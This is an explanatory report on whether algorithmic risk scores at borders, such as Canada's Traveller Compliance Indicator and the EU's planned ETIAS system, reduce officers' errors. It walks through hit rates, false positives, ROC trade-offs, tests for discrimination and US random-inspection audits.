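# Do algorithmic risk scores reduce the errors of border officers?

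## How a border check works and where a risk score enters it

A border risk score is a number or flag, computed from data, that estimates how likely a traveller or a consignment of goods is to break a rule. Customs and immigration agencies give officers these scores as one of several pieces of evidence for deciding whether to release a traveller or order a longer inspection. Agencies want help with this decision because officers can closely inspect only a small share of travellers, and most travellers have done nothing wrong. An officer can err by searching someone innocent or by releasing someone carrying contraband. It is hard to measure whether a score reduces these errors because nobody ordinarily learns what the released travellers were carrying.

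The main example in this section is Canada, where the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) handles both customs and immigration at the border. CBSA's *International Customs Day 2026* (2026) reports over 82 million travellers in 2025 and more than 8,500 uniformed officers. The agency has been trying out a risk score at a few land crossings since 2023.

### From the airline's data to the search room

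Before a flight to Toronto lands, the airline sends the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) two sets of data about each passenger. Advance passenger information covers the passenger's identity and travel document, roughly what is on the photo page of a passport. The passenger name record is the airline's own booking file. According to CBSA guidelines, it may include contact and payment details, the travel agent, check-in status, seat and baggage.

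The agency's National Targeting Centre analyses both sets. According to CBSA's *Evaluation of travellers processing through a GBA+ lens*, an internal study of how border checks affect different groups of people, staff at the centre look for passengers they suspect of being high-risk and issue "targets", which identify passengers for airport officers to examine. It is hard for an outsider to judge how well this triage works. NSIRA, Canada's independent watchdog for national security agencies, examined its legality in the *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)*. The review found that the agency's use of the data complied with the Customs Act, but that the agency did not document its triage in a way that let anyone verify compliance with the regulations on passenger information.

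After landing, every passenger goes through primary inspection, a short first check. At many airports it begins at a kiosk. Its software checks the passenger's declaration, mostly for inconsistent answers, and prints a receipt with cues for the officer, who makes the final decision. Elsewhere the officer does the whole check in person.

Officers have very little time for each traveller. The only available estimate, from Gao's *Why border security is moving beyond the checkpoint*, is "perhaps 30 to 60 seconds". Gao works for Securiport, a company that sells border-screening systems, and uses the figure to argue for more screening before arrival. During the check, the officer has to decide whether the passport is genuine, check whether the traveller is on a watchlist, and judge from the traveller's manner and answers whether something is wrong. The officer has to consider any risk score shown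 on the screen in the same short time.

The officer then releases the traveller or refers them to secondary inspection, which is a longer check. This may only involve paying duty on a purchase or sorting out a missing paper, but it can also involve an immigration investigation or a luggage search. If officers suspect that someone has hidden goods on their body, they may carry out a personal search with a superintendent's authority. A mistaken referral can therefore put an innocent traveller through anything from a few minutes' delay to a strip search, and a count of mistaken referrals does not show this difference.

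CBSA sorts referrals into three types:

- **Mandatory referrals** leave the officer no choice. A rule of the agency or of another government department requires further documents or an examination, as when a student arrives to collect a study permit.
- **Selective referrals** rest on the officer's suspicion that a decision on release needs further examination.
- **Random referrals** come from a system, sometimes a computer, that picks people or shipments in no predictable pattern.

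A risk score can change only the selective referrals. A comparison of total referrals before and after a score is introduced will therefore include many paperwork referrals that the score can't affect. The agency's evaluators excluded mandatory referrals for a similar reason when they studied officers' judgement. They also excluded selective referrals from kiosks, because kiosks use different logic from officers. Most random referrals find nothing, but they are useful for measurement because they provide information about travellers whom no one suspected.

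Officers have less advance information about drivers at a land crossing than about air passengers, because no airline has sent a booking file. The officer in the booth works from the driver's documents, the licence plate, any records in the agency's databases and a brief conversation.

### Matches, rules and learned scores

Automated warnings at the border come from quite different procedures and go wrong in different ways, though press coverage tends to call them all AI.

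Watchlist software compares a traveller's name, birth date, document number or face with a list of specific people or documents that an authority has already flagged. False matches typically occur because the traveller shares a name with somebody on the list or because the entry is out of date. The software also misses people who are carrying something illegal but are not on any list.

A scenario, or screening rule, is a combination of indicators, chosen by a person, that describes a type of journey or traveller. The computer flags any passenger whose data fit it. An invented example is a one-way ticket, bought in cash two days before departure, on a route where officers have recently found drugs. CBSA's targeting centre builds its scenarios from recent large seizures, past enforcement and intelligence. The centre reviews each scenario for its operational impact before activating it, and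 the agency reviews it every 12 months for its effect on human rights, civil liberties and privacy. A supervisor can read a scenario and question an indicator such as the cash payment, but the scenario can include only patterns that the people who wrote it had already thought of.

A statistical score is based on past cases rather than on rules someone wrote. An algorithm finds which features went together with violations in old records and assigns each new case a probability or a rank. CBSA has such a tool for goods. According to its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for the Export Compliance Dashboard, the software compares an exporter's declaration with historical records, gives the shipment a "risk probability score" and flags missing or anomalous entries. Officers use the result to choose shipments for physical examination. CBSA says on its page about the dashboard that it will not use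 the tool to target individuals. A score learned from inspections reflects any peculiarities of those inspections, including whom officers chose to stop.

Officers in most countries already have watchlists, and many at airports also have scenarios. In the rest of this report, "officers alone" therefore means officers who lack the risk score but usually still have documents and watchlist checks.

### Canada's Traveller Compliance Indicator

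The Traveller Compliance Indicator (TCI) is a statistical score for people that CBSA developed in-house. CBSA's *Departmental Plan (2023 to 2024)* gives an early statement of its purpose, which is to help officers decide on secondary examination, "thereby reducing the likelihood of referrals for compliant travellers", based on those travellers' history of compliance. The stated aim was to reduce false positives. That passage does not set a goal of catching more smugglers, although the same plan also mentions focusing resources on higher risks.

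*Travellers to Canada face AI screening* (Moosapeta, 2025) gives the fullest account of how the score is produced and used. Canada's border agency built the model from five years of its own traveller data. When someone arrives, the system draws on several existing databases in real time. Its inputs include the person's travel history in the agency's records, the means of transport, whether the person travels alone, the type of identification, and vehicle details such as the licence plate. The system computes a compliance score from these inputs, and the officer gets a flag showing whether the traveller's "information matches a compliance pattern".

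Other accounts describe the output the other way round. CP24's *Border agency expands use of tool to identify 'higher-risk travellers'* describes the tool as flagging people at higher risk of violating border requirements. The two descriptions may refer to opposite ends of one scale, but mistaken flags would lead to different errors. An officer may release a smuggler who is wrongly flagged as compliant, or needlessly search a traveller who is wrongly flagged as a risk. An evaluation needs to establish which flag the officer sees, and what the screen shows for a traveller with no history. The agency's spokesperson, Luke Reimer, told CTV News that the tool should help officers process compliant travellers faster and "focus on unknown and higher-risk travellers". This groups first-time visitors, about whom the agency simply has little data, with suspects.

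Reimer also stressed that the indicator does not replace officers' judgement or determine outcomes, and that the decision to refer rests with the officer. (What the law requires of such human review is a matter for the later section on sharing the work.)

In September 2025 the TCI was running at six land ports of entry, which the government had not named, in a pilot that began in 2023. The agency planned to extend it to all land ports by late 2027. CBSA's *Fact sheets* (2026) count 117 land-border crossings. Moosapeta reports that airports and seaports will follow, but Reimer gave no timeline for them. CBSA's *2026 to 2027 Departmental Plan* announces a new computer system for officers at highway and ferry ports, with "data analytics capabilities to assist officers in decision-making". The indicator would fit naturally into this system, though the plan's announcement mentions only analytics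 in general.

The public record on the TCI is generous about money. Development cost about $15.3 million, slightly under budget, and the agency expects to spend about $700,000 a year on upkeep. About accuracy it is thin. Neither Reimer's reported answers to CTV News nor Moosapeta's account of the agency's report to the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, gives any of the following:

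- the share of flagged travellers who turned out to be in violation
- the share of violators to whom the tool gave a good score
- the change in fruitless referrals at the six pilot ports

Such figures may well exist, perhaps in the Treasury Board report itself, but Moosapeta relays only the report's caution that an officer who acts on an inaccurate recommendation could cause longer-term effects.

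Reimer supplied numbers of secondary examinations, which CP24 summarises as largely steady or declining over the previous year. These numbers provide little evidence about the tool's effect, because the agency counted 12% fewer travellers in 2025 than in 2024, and a fall in traffic can reduce examinations by itself. Reimer's statement about the reduction in fruitless referrals was a forecast ("we expect"), although the agency had a pilot to draw on by then. Ebrahim Bagheri, a University of Toronto professor who works on responsible AI development, told CTV News that such a system improves only if its owner allows independent scrutiny. Bagheri's main worry was bias, but the same point applies to accuracy.

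### Europe's ETIAS

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will apply screening rules before the traveller sets out. According to the Government of the Netherlands, citizens of 59 visa-exempt countries will need an authorisation for short stays in 30 European countries. Applicants will fill in an online form and pay €20. According to Mondo's *ETIAS mijenja putovanja u EU*, a report from Bosnia and Herzegovina, the form will ask about education, current employment, past convictions and stays in conflict zones, among other things. Most applicants should have an answer within minutes, but some cases may take up to 30 days.

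The automatic check includes a comparison with watchlists and other databases and, separately, a set of screening rules. Under the 2018 EU regulation that created ETIAS, these rules compare the application with risk indicators, which are combinations of traits such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. The indicators are meant to point to a security, irregular-migration or epidemic risk. Officials define them partly from statistics, such as unusual rates of overstaying among particular groups of travellers, so ETIAS falls somewhere between a hand-written scenario and a learned score. An application that fits an indicator goes to staff in a member state, who decide it by hand.

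ETIAS has not yet screened any travellers, and its launch date slipped several times during 2026. In August, Euronews' *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely* (2026) reported the delay. In the autumn, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!*, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told member states that the system would start in 2027, without naming a day. Mondo's report from November 2026, the latest on its status, says ETIAS is still not operating. It quotes a Croatian border official, Denis Kukec, who thinks even April 2027 is very doubtful because of problems with collecting the fee abroad, and that autumn or the end of that year is more realistic. ETIAS can therefore illustrate how an agency designs screening rules, but it provides no evidence on errors. Once it is running, border guards will still check every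 arrival, since an authorisation will not guarantee entry.

### Four outcomes and three rates

Every check has one of four outcomes, depending on the officer's decision and whether there was a violation. Each letter stands for the number of travellers in its cell.

| | Violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer refers** | Hit (a) | False positive (b) |
| **Officer releases** | Miss (c) | Correct release (d) |

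A false positive is a referral that finds no violation. A miss is a violation that goes undetected. A miss can be recorded as a false positive if the secondary inspection fails, for example because the officer overlooks a smuggler's hidden compartment.

Three rates follow from the table:

- The **hit rate** is a / (a + b), the share of referrals that find a violation.
- The **interception rate** is a / (a + c), the share of all violations that the checks find.
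- The **base rate** is (a + c) / (a + b + c + d), the share of all travellers who are in violation.

An agency knows its hit rate from its own files, since it inspected everyone in the top row. It cannot compute the interception rate or the base rate from those files, because both depend on c, the number of misses, and the misses were not inspected. Agencies usually estimate both rates from random inspections. When the base rate is very low, even a good score produces mostly false positives, for arithmetical reasons explained in the next section.

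CBSA publishes some figures of this kind for its operations as a whole, and calls the hit rate the "resultant rate". In the three most recently reported fiscal years, selective examinations of travellers' goods had a resultant rate 15.8, 17.3 and 13.7 times that of random ones, against a target of at least 10. For commercial goods, random examinations produced a result in 0.22%, 0.14% and 0.14% of cases. The agency's commercial examinations led to a finding against a trader in 1.92%, 1.5% and 1.42% of cases, or about one in 70 in the latest year. CBSA has just set a target that at least 18% of examinations of air passengers and others whom its targeting centre singles out should lead to a result, but it has no figures to report yet.

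The ratio of 13.7 is good evidence that selection beats chance, but it does not show how many violations officers miss. Suppose that random examinations sample all travellers evenly and are as thorough as selective ones. If officers selected one traveller in a hundred, a ratio of 13.7 would mean that they intercepted about 14% of violations. If they selected one in a thousand, it would mean about 1.4%. An undeclared sausage and a kilogram of cocaine also each count as one result in the ratio. CBSA's evaluators acknowledge that the resultant rate is only one metric of risk among several, and that they did not focus on the value or quantity of what officers seized.

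These totals also cannot be credited to any particular tool. The evaluators found it difficult to isolate why an officer had referred a given traveller, because experience, training, enforcement trends and other information all feed into the decision. An officer may follow a risk score, ignore it, or use it only when it agrees with a suspicion already formed, so the accuracy of the TCI on its own, even if the agency published it, would not show what happens at the booth. The useful comparison is between an officer with documents, watchlists and a minute of conversation and an officer who also has the score, to see which makes fewer errors with the same stream of travellers, counting both the innocent people stopped and the violations missed.

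## Deciding what to compare

Canada's border agency wants its compliance indicator to help it refer fewer innocent travellers. An agency can do that without any score by referring fewer people and accepting that more violations will get through. A claim that a score reduces false positives therefore means little unless the agency also reports how the number of referrals or misses changed.

### One improvement, two ways to use it

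In an invented example, 1,000,000 travellers cross a border and 1,000 of them are in violation. For scale, Medill on the Hill's *Lawmakers push to expand border scanning technology* (2026) quotes a senior US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) official as saying that its staff process more than a million travellers on a typical day. Officers without a score refer 20,000 people and find 150 violations. The other 19,850 referrals are false positives, so the hit rate is 0.75%. Although this rate is low, it is 7.5 times what chance would give, because 20,000 people picked at random would include only about 20 violators.

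Now suppose a score doubles the officers' hit rate to 1.5%. If they go on referring 20,000 people, they find 300 violations, but false positives fall by less than 1%, to 19,700. Alternatively, the agency can cut referrals to 10,000. The officers then find 150 violations, as before, and false positives fall by about half, to 9,850.

| | Officers alone | With score, same referrals | With score, half the referrals |
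|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Violations found | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| Misses | 850 | 700 | 850 |
| False positives | 19,850 | 19,700 | 9,850 |
| Hit rate | 0.75% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Share of innocent travellers referred | 1.99% | 1.97% | 0.99% |

False positives fall by much only when the agency refers fewer people. What the score contributes is that the agency can do so without missing more violations than before. (A real score might do slightly better than the last column, because the agency would drop the referrals with the lowest scores, which find the fewest violations.)

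The cause is the low base rate. There are 999 innocent travellers for every violator, so even a small error rate among the innocent produces many false flags. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) gives the example of an extremely good test that detects 99% of violators and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. At the invented border, this test would catch 990 of the 1,000 violators but also flag 9,990 innocent people, so about 91% of its flags would be wrong.

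The same test thus has an error rate of 1% or 91%, depending on the denominator. The 1% is the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent travellers whom officers refer, or b / (b + d) in the letters of the previous section. The 91% is the false discovery rate, which is the share of referrals that find nothing, b / (a + b), or one minus the hit rate. A seller can truthfully quote the false positive rate to a buyer who wanted to know the false discovery rate.

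### The trade-off curve

The agency can choose the threshold of a score. A lower threshold catches more violations but also stops more innocent people. Plotting misses against false positives for every possible threshold gives a curve. At the invented border, the curve runs from 1,000 misses and no false positives, where officers refer nobody, to no misses and 999,000 false positives, where they refer everyone and search perfectly. The closer a curve runs to the corner where both errors are zero, the better. Statisticians usually draw it the other way up, with the vertical axis showing the share of violations found, and call it a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

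If one system has fewer misses than another at every number of false positives, its curve lies wholly below the other's, and it is the better system however serious the agency considers a miss. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) makes this point and adds that no general conclusion can be drawn when two curves cross. According to *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026), this kind of dominance is the only objective ranking of such curves. In practice, *Population and Empirical PR Curves* notes, curves cross more often than not.

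Suppose score A relies on records of past seizures. It is very good at identifying a few known smugglers and poor at everything else. Score B uses broader travel data and performs more evenly across cases.

| Referrals | Score A: misses / false positives | Score B: misses / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 880 / 4,880 | 920 / 4,920 |
| 10,000 | 840 / 9,840 | 840 / 9,840 |
| 20,000 | 800 / 19,800 | 740 / 19,740 |

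A port with staff for 5,000 secondary inspections should choose A, and one with staff for 20,000 should choose B. Developers often avoid this choice by quoting the area under the ROC curve, which averages performance over all thresholds, including those that would require officers to search half of all travellers, which no port could do. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* shows that this measure can rank the less useful of two systems first.

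Officers working without the score usually provide only one point, because they have not been asked to work at different referral levels. If that point lies above the score's curve, the score would produce fewer errors of both kinds at some threshold. If it lies below, the officers are picking up something that is missing from the data.

### Weighing a miss against a needless search

When neither system dominates, somebody has to decide how bad each error is. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, set the cost of a miss at one and give a false positive a relative cost, here called w. The total cost of a system is then

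misses + w × false positives.

A plain accuracy figure assumes w = 1, which counts the two errors equally. At the invented border, officers alone make 20,700 errors, an accuracy of 97.9%. A system that refers nobody to secondary inspection makes 1,000, an accuracy of 99.9%. A border score's accuracy is therefore close to meaningless as evidence.

We can work out a more sensible weight from the agency's choices. Officers alone find 150 violations and make 19,850 needless referrals, or about 132 for each violation. An agency that keeps them at it is acting as though a miss were at least 132 times as bad as a needless referral, if we ignore the smugglers whom the checks deter. With the score, keeping referrals at 20,000 finds 150 more violations than halving them, but adds 9,850 needless referrals. Keeping them at 20,000 is therefore better only if a miss is more than about 66 times as bad as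 a needless referral. The agency and the legislature have to judge how bad a miss is, because the ratio can't be derived from statistics.

They need not agree on an exact ratio, though. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes cost curves, which show the lowest loss a system can achieve at each relative weighting of the two errors. A reader can use them to see which system is better at each ratio, and may find that the same system is better at every ratio in dispute.

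### Officers alone, score alone, officers with score

An accurate score helps only if officers use it well, so Ben-Michael and colleagues compare three systems, which at a border would be:

- **Officers alone**, with their usual documents and watchlists.
- **Score alone**, where the computer refers everyone above a threshold.
- **Officers with score**, where the officer sees the score and decides.

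The agency can decide whether to introduce the score by comparing officers working alone with officers who see the score. Testing the score alone is also worthwhile, even where the law would never allow it to be used that way, because it helps to explain the result. If the score alone does better than officers with the score, the officers are making decisions worse when they override it. If officers with the score do better than either alone, they are adding something the score misses, perhaps from the conversation at the booth.

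The comparison must also hold the number of referrals constant or show the full trade-off between false positives and false negatives. Otherwise, an agency that introduced a score and began referring fewer travellers in the same month could credit the score with a fall in false positives that came from making fewer referrals.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the framework to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendation in only some cases. In interim data on 1,891 first arrests, the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The algorithm alone did worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on more people. A score can therefore fail to help even when its user can reject its mistakes.

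### What a hit rate leaves out

A hit rate is computed only from the people whom officers referred. If the invented border had 5,000 violators instead of 1,000, and officers still found 150 among 20,000 referrals, the hit rate would still be 0.75%, but misses would rise from 850 to 4,850. Officers can also raise the hit rate by doing less work and referring only the most blatant cases. If they referred 100 people and found 50 of the original 1,000 violators, the hit rate would be 50%, but they would miss 950.

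*U.S. Customs Service* (2000), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office, covers two fiscal years in which about 140 million passengers arrived at American airports on international flights and inspectors carried out personal searches on about 102,000 of them. Inspectors found contraband on about 3% of passengers whom they only frisked, 23% of those strip-searched and 31% of those X-rayed. The auditors had no data on passengers who were not searched, so these rates do not show how much contraband came through.

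Customs then changed its search rules. *Report Says Customs Targeted Black Women for Drug Searches* (2000), an article in a drug-policy campaign's newsletter, reports the service's own figures for the following months. Invasive searches fell by more than half compared with the same period a year earlier, while seizures from them rose by 18%. If the figures are right, Customs invasively searched far fewer innocent people without needing a risk score. Misses may have fallen too, but they may equally have risen if more drugs were arriving that year.

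A randomised comparison avoids part of this difficulty. If chance decides which travellers meet an officer with a score, two equally large groups will contain about the same number of violators. Suppose that officers with the score find 300 violators and officers alone find 150. The officers with the score must then have missed about 150 fewer, although nobody knows how many were missed in either group. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove the corresponding result for bail, where the court learns only how released defendants behave, whereas a border agency learns only about the travellers it inspects. The border comparison also requires secondary inspections to be equally thorough in both groups. To learn the total number of misses, an agency still needs random inspections.

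### What counts as a violation

We have so far treated all violations alike, but a violation might be an undeclared bottle of spirits, a refused entry or a smuggled weapon, and a score can detect one type well and another badly. Suppose the 150 violations found by officers alone comprise 140 undeclared purchases and 10 weapons, and the 300 found with the score comprise 295 purchases and 5 weapons. The score would then have doubled the hit rate while halving the number of weapons found.

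The three outcomes also differ in how well they can test the score. Whether a traveler is carrying a weapon is a matter of fact, but weapons are so rare that a pilot at a few ports may find hardly any, with or without the score. Undeclared purchases are common enough to count, but few people would think that finding them justifies a national system. A refused entry is itself an officer's decision, so if the officer in secondary inspection has seen the high score, the score may influence the outcome used to test it. An evaluation should therefore report each outcome separately, and the agency should name the one that matters most before seeing the results.

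Agencies sometimes set a target without deciding how to measure it. GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) examines the X-ray machines CBP uses to scan vehicles at land crossings. In 2015 CBP set a requirement to inspect all "high-risk" commercial vehicles and containers. Ten years later, GAO found that CBP had not clearly defined "high-risk". Officials said the definition might change over time and between modes of transport, and they had not reported any results because they were unsure how CBP had meant to measure them. The definition matters because an agency that classifies only a few vehicles as high-risk can inspect all of them and still miss most of the drugs.

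In January 2026 CBP told GAO that it had replaced the measure, along with another undefined one, with mean downtime and mean time between failures, which both measure the machines' reliability. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented. The new measures are useful for checking whether the scanners are working, but they don't show whether officers are inspecting the right vehicles.

The same audit shows how the number of false positives depends on the outcome chosen. According to CBP officials, scans led to almost 28,000 referrals of passenger vehicles in fiscal year 2024. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the scanners in the passenger lanes contributed to 48 seizures, mainly of drugs. The periods differ, so the two numbers don't give a proper hit rate, but fewer than one referral in 500 appears to have led to a seizure. Whether the rest were all false positives depends on whether a hidden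 passenger or an undeclared purchase counts as a hit.

### Comparing errors between groups

A score that reduces errors overall can increase them for some travellers. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) points out that one system can dominate another across the whole population and still do worse on particular subgroups. An evaluator therefore needs the trade-off for each group as well as for all travellers together.

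Since agencies mostly have hit rates, investigators often compare those, in what is called an outcome test. If searches of one group find contraband less often than searches of another, officers seem to be searching the first group on weaker evidence. In a 2000 audit, GAO found that among US citizens whom inspectors had frisked in fiscal year 1998, Black women were nine times as likely as white women to be X-rayed as well, but the X-rays were less than half as likely to find contraband on them.

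Equal hit rates, however, do not prove equal treatment. Consider two invented groups:

- Group X has 1,000 travellers with a 2% chance of carrying contraband and 1,000 with a 4% chance. Officers search only the second thousand and find contraband on 40, a hit rate of 4%.
- Group Y has 1,000 travellers with a 2% chance and 1,000 with a 6% chance. Officers search all 2,000 and find contraband on 80, also a hit rate of 4%.

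Officers search travellers with a 2% risk if they are in group Y but not if they are in group X. They search about half of the innocent people in group X and all of those in group Y. The outcome test does not detect this, because discrimination concerns the least suspicious person officers are willing to search, while the hit rate is an average over everyone they search. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

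The test can also suggest bias where there is none. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which officers search every driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband, whatever the driver's race. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. The hit rates are then 75% for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers, so the officers look biased against Black drivers even though they applied the same rule to everyone.

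Simoiu and colleagues also looked for the problem in real data, using 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. They used a statistical model to estimate the level of suspicion at which officers search each group. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers found contraband more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), which on the outcome test suggests bias against white drivers. But the model's estimates suggest that officers searched Black drivers on less suspicion, at a 6% chance of finding contraband, compared with 9% for white drivers. This result depends on the model's assumptions. The data also did not record what officers suspected, so the lower threshold might reflect suspicion of more serious contraband.

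Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, offer a simpler check that combines search rates and hit rates. They prove that if officers search one group more often and find contraband on it less often, the officers are applying a lower standard of suspicion to that group. The proof requires a condition on how risk is distributed in the two groups, roughly that guilty and innocent people are equally hard to tell apart in both. The check is inconclusive when the group searched more often also has the higher hit rate, as in Raleigh. Inspectors X-rayed Black women more often than white women and found contraband on them less often, so by this test they applied a lower standard to Black women, provided that the condition held among the passengers they had already chosen to frisk.

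## Measuring how well officers do without a score

To show that a score has reduced errors, an agency must know how many errors its officers made without it. Its files cover the false positives but not the misses. The most direct way to measure misses is to stop some of the travellers officers have just released and search them thoroughly. American border agencies began doing this in 1995 and continued at land crossings until the pandemic. Their estimates are old, patchy and partly secret, but they are the best available evidence on what officers miss.

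### Finding misses by random inspection

Suppose a computer picks travellers at random from those whom officers have cleared, and inspectors search each of them as carefully as they would search a suspect. Every violation they find is one that the ordinary check missed. If one traveller in a thousand in the sample has a violation, then about one in a thousand of all the cleared travellers got through with one. The agency can therefore estimate its interception rate as

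T / (T + r × N),

where T is the number of violations that officers found through targeted checks, r is the violation rate in the random sample, and N is the number of travellers whom nobody otherwise inspected.

At the invented border of the previous section, officers refer 20,000 of 1,000,000 travellers, find 150 violations and miss 850. That leaves N = 980,000 travellers who were not referred. A random sample of 12,000 of them would contain about 10 violators on average. Suppose that, by chance, the sample contains 12, a rate of 0.1%. The agency would then estimate 980 misses and an interception rate of 150 / (150 + 980), or 13%. The true rate is 15%.

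The agency was lucky that its estimate was so close. When a sample turns up 12 violations, the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95 of 100 such samples) runs from about 6 to 21. The agency can therefore conclude only that its officers missed between about 500 and 1,700 violations, and so intercepted between 8% and 23% of the total.

The precision of the estimate depends on how many violations the sample contains, and violations are rare. To estimate misses to within 10%, inspectors would have to find about 380 violations, which at this border would take some 440,000 random searches. That is 22 times as many searches as officers carry out on people they suspect. Random inspection can therefore give a good estimate for a large agency over a year, but only a rough one for a single port.

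Random inspection is also a poor way to detect an improvement. If a score doubled the number of violators officers caught from 150 to 300, the number they missed would fall from 850 to 700, and the expected number of violators in the random sample would fall from about 10 to about 9. Nobody could distinguish that drop from chance, whereas the 150 extra catches would appear in the agency's files. Random inspection is more useful for establishing how much officers miss without a score, and so how much a score could help.

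The formula also assumes that a full search finds everything. If inspectors overlook a fifth of violations in both targeted and random searches, an estimated interception rate of 15% should be 12%, because some of the smugglers whom officers referred also got away. The error can be larger if only the random searches are careless. If the inspectors at the invented border had found 6 violations in their random sample instead of 12, the agency would have estimated that its officers intercept 23% of violations rather than 13%.

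### COMPEX and INTEX

The US Customs Service started its random inspections, called COMPEX, in 1995. By fiscal year 1997 it was running them at 20 airports and about 70 land ports, and it sampled about 12,000 travellers a year at each of the large ones, or 33 a day. The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), then a separate agency that decided whom to admit to the country, began a smaller pilot called INTEX in fiscal year 1998. GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) gives both agencies' estimates for fiscal year 2000:

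| | Land ports | Airports |
|---|---|---|
| Serious customs violations that Customs caught | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| Effectiveness of Customs' targeted checks relative to random ones | 12.6 times | 15.6 times |
| Inadmissible people whom the INS stopped | 20.3% | 42.4% |

On these figures, Customs missed about five out of six serious violations at land ports and four out of five at airports, even though its inspectors chose whom to search far better than chance would. (Canada's agency reports similar ratios for travellers' goods, though the two countries may not count the same violations.)

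As with the Canadian ratios, both results can hold because inspectors searched so few people. If the ratios and the interception rates refer to the same violations, Customs searched about 1.4% of travellers at land ports and 1.6% at airports. Searching the same number of travellers at random would have caught about 1.5% of violations. The interception rate was therefore low mainly because there were so few searches. A score that doubled the inspectors' hit rate at land ports, without more searches, would still have left about 70% of serious violations undetected.

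GAO doubted that the estimates were reliable. In the summer of 2001, its auditors watched both programmes at Los Angeles airport and at San Ysidro, a land crossing near San Diego. Customs required every passenger to have an equal chance of selection for COMPEX, but at San Ysidro it left out pedestrians and bus passengers, about a third of the port's international travellers. An inspector watching two queues at Los Angeles told the auditors that he always picked from the same one. The auditors also saw inspectors look over a car briefly, apparently without interviewing the occupants or running the computer checks, both of which the rules required.

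INTEX had the same kinds of problems and a much smaller sample. Large ports were scheduled to inspect five travellers a day, medium ports three and small ports one. Even if all 11 airports had been large and had never skipped a day, they would have inspected only about 20,000 people a year. If one admitted traveller in a thousand was inadmissible, they would have found about 20 such people. No port completed its schedule. In fiscal year 1999, Kennedy airport in New York carried out 95% of its planned inspections and San Juan, Puerto Rico, 45%. An inspector at San Ysidro ignored the time and lane that the computer had chosen, and said he had received neither formal training nor the manual. The INS also had not chosen the participating ports at random, so it could not use the results to estimate rates at other ports.

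The auditors saw only two ports and warned that these might not be typical. Cursory random searches like those they saw find fewer violations, which makes officers look better than they are. Leaving out pedestrians could bias the estimate in either direction. The Customs figures of 15% and 20% are therefore rough, and they are probably too high if the carelessness at San Ysidro was common. The INS figures, including the 42.4%, deserve little weight.

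Results also varied a great deal between ports. For its 2000 audit of personal searches, GAO obtained the COMPEX ratios for four airports:

| | Fiscal year 1997 | Fiscal year 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago O'Hare | 14.21 | 13.12 |
| Los Angeles | 4.35 | 14.80 |
| Miami | 5.30 | 6.30 |
| New York (Kennedy) | 1.46 | 3.30 |

Some of this is surely noise, since the random sample at any one airport contains so few violations. Los Angeles may not really have tripled its performance in a year. But inspectors at Kennedy apparently did little better in 1997 than if they had picked passengers at random, although Kennedy and Miami led the country in drug seizures in both years. An airport that receives a lot of drugs can seize a lot of them without being good at choosing whom to search. For the same reason, comparing a few pilot ports with the rest of the country is a poor way to judge a score. The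 six Canadian ports trying out the Traveller Compliance Indicator may have differed from the others before the trial.

### The land border interception rate

The INS abandoned INTEX after the pilot, but COMPEX continued, and in 2003 the new agency CBP took over both customs and immigration inspections. GAO's *Land Ports of Entry* (2019) describes the later version of the programme. A computer randomly selects private vehicles that officers have cleared, and other checks follow a standard list, so inspectors can no longer pick from a favourite queue. CBP uses the results to calculate a "land border interception rate", the share of all major violations in private vehicles that its officers catch. It uses the formula above, with N as the number of travellers whom officers did not refer to secondary inspection. Major violations range from a terrorism-related arrest to an agricultural offence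 that leads to a fine.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees CBP, considers the rate too sensitive to publish. GAO could disclose only that CBP exceeded its target in every fiscal year from 2015 to 2018. Officials had set the target after changing their methods in 2015 and had not reviewed it since, because the measure was for internal use. DHS agreed to set a more ambitious target.

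CBP does publish another COMPEX result, the share of private vehicles whose occupants comply with all laws and rules. It was over 99% in each of those four years.

Private vehicles are also the easiest traffic to sample. CBP had been collecting data on pedestrians since 2015 but was still working out how to make the results reliable. It considered extending the programme to lorries but decided against it. Officials said that violations are rarer in commercial vehicles, which would require a large sample, and that each inspection takes longer. An agency that wants to test a cargo score would face the same difficulties.

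CBP also measures misses with covert testers, who present false documents, pose as the holder of somebody else's passport or carry simulated contraband, and it records whether officers stop them. Because the agency knows that every tester is in violation, it needs far fewer tests than random searches. One of its assessments combined 129 tests of forged documents and impostors at 24 land ports and airports. If those tests were independent, they would give the miss rate to within about 9 percentage points, whereas 12,000 random searches at the invented border gave only a very broad estimate.

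But the agency chooses what to test, so a high detection rate for its own forgeries may not mean that officers catch many real smugglers, who choose their methods to avoid detection. Covert tests also don't measure false positives, because they involve no innocent travellers. CBP withholds these results too, and GAO found that CBP's comprehensive analyses omitted 135 of the 213 tests at land ports between fiscal years 2013 and 2018.

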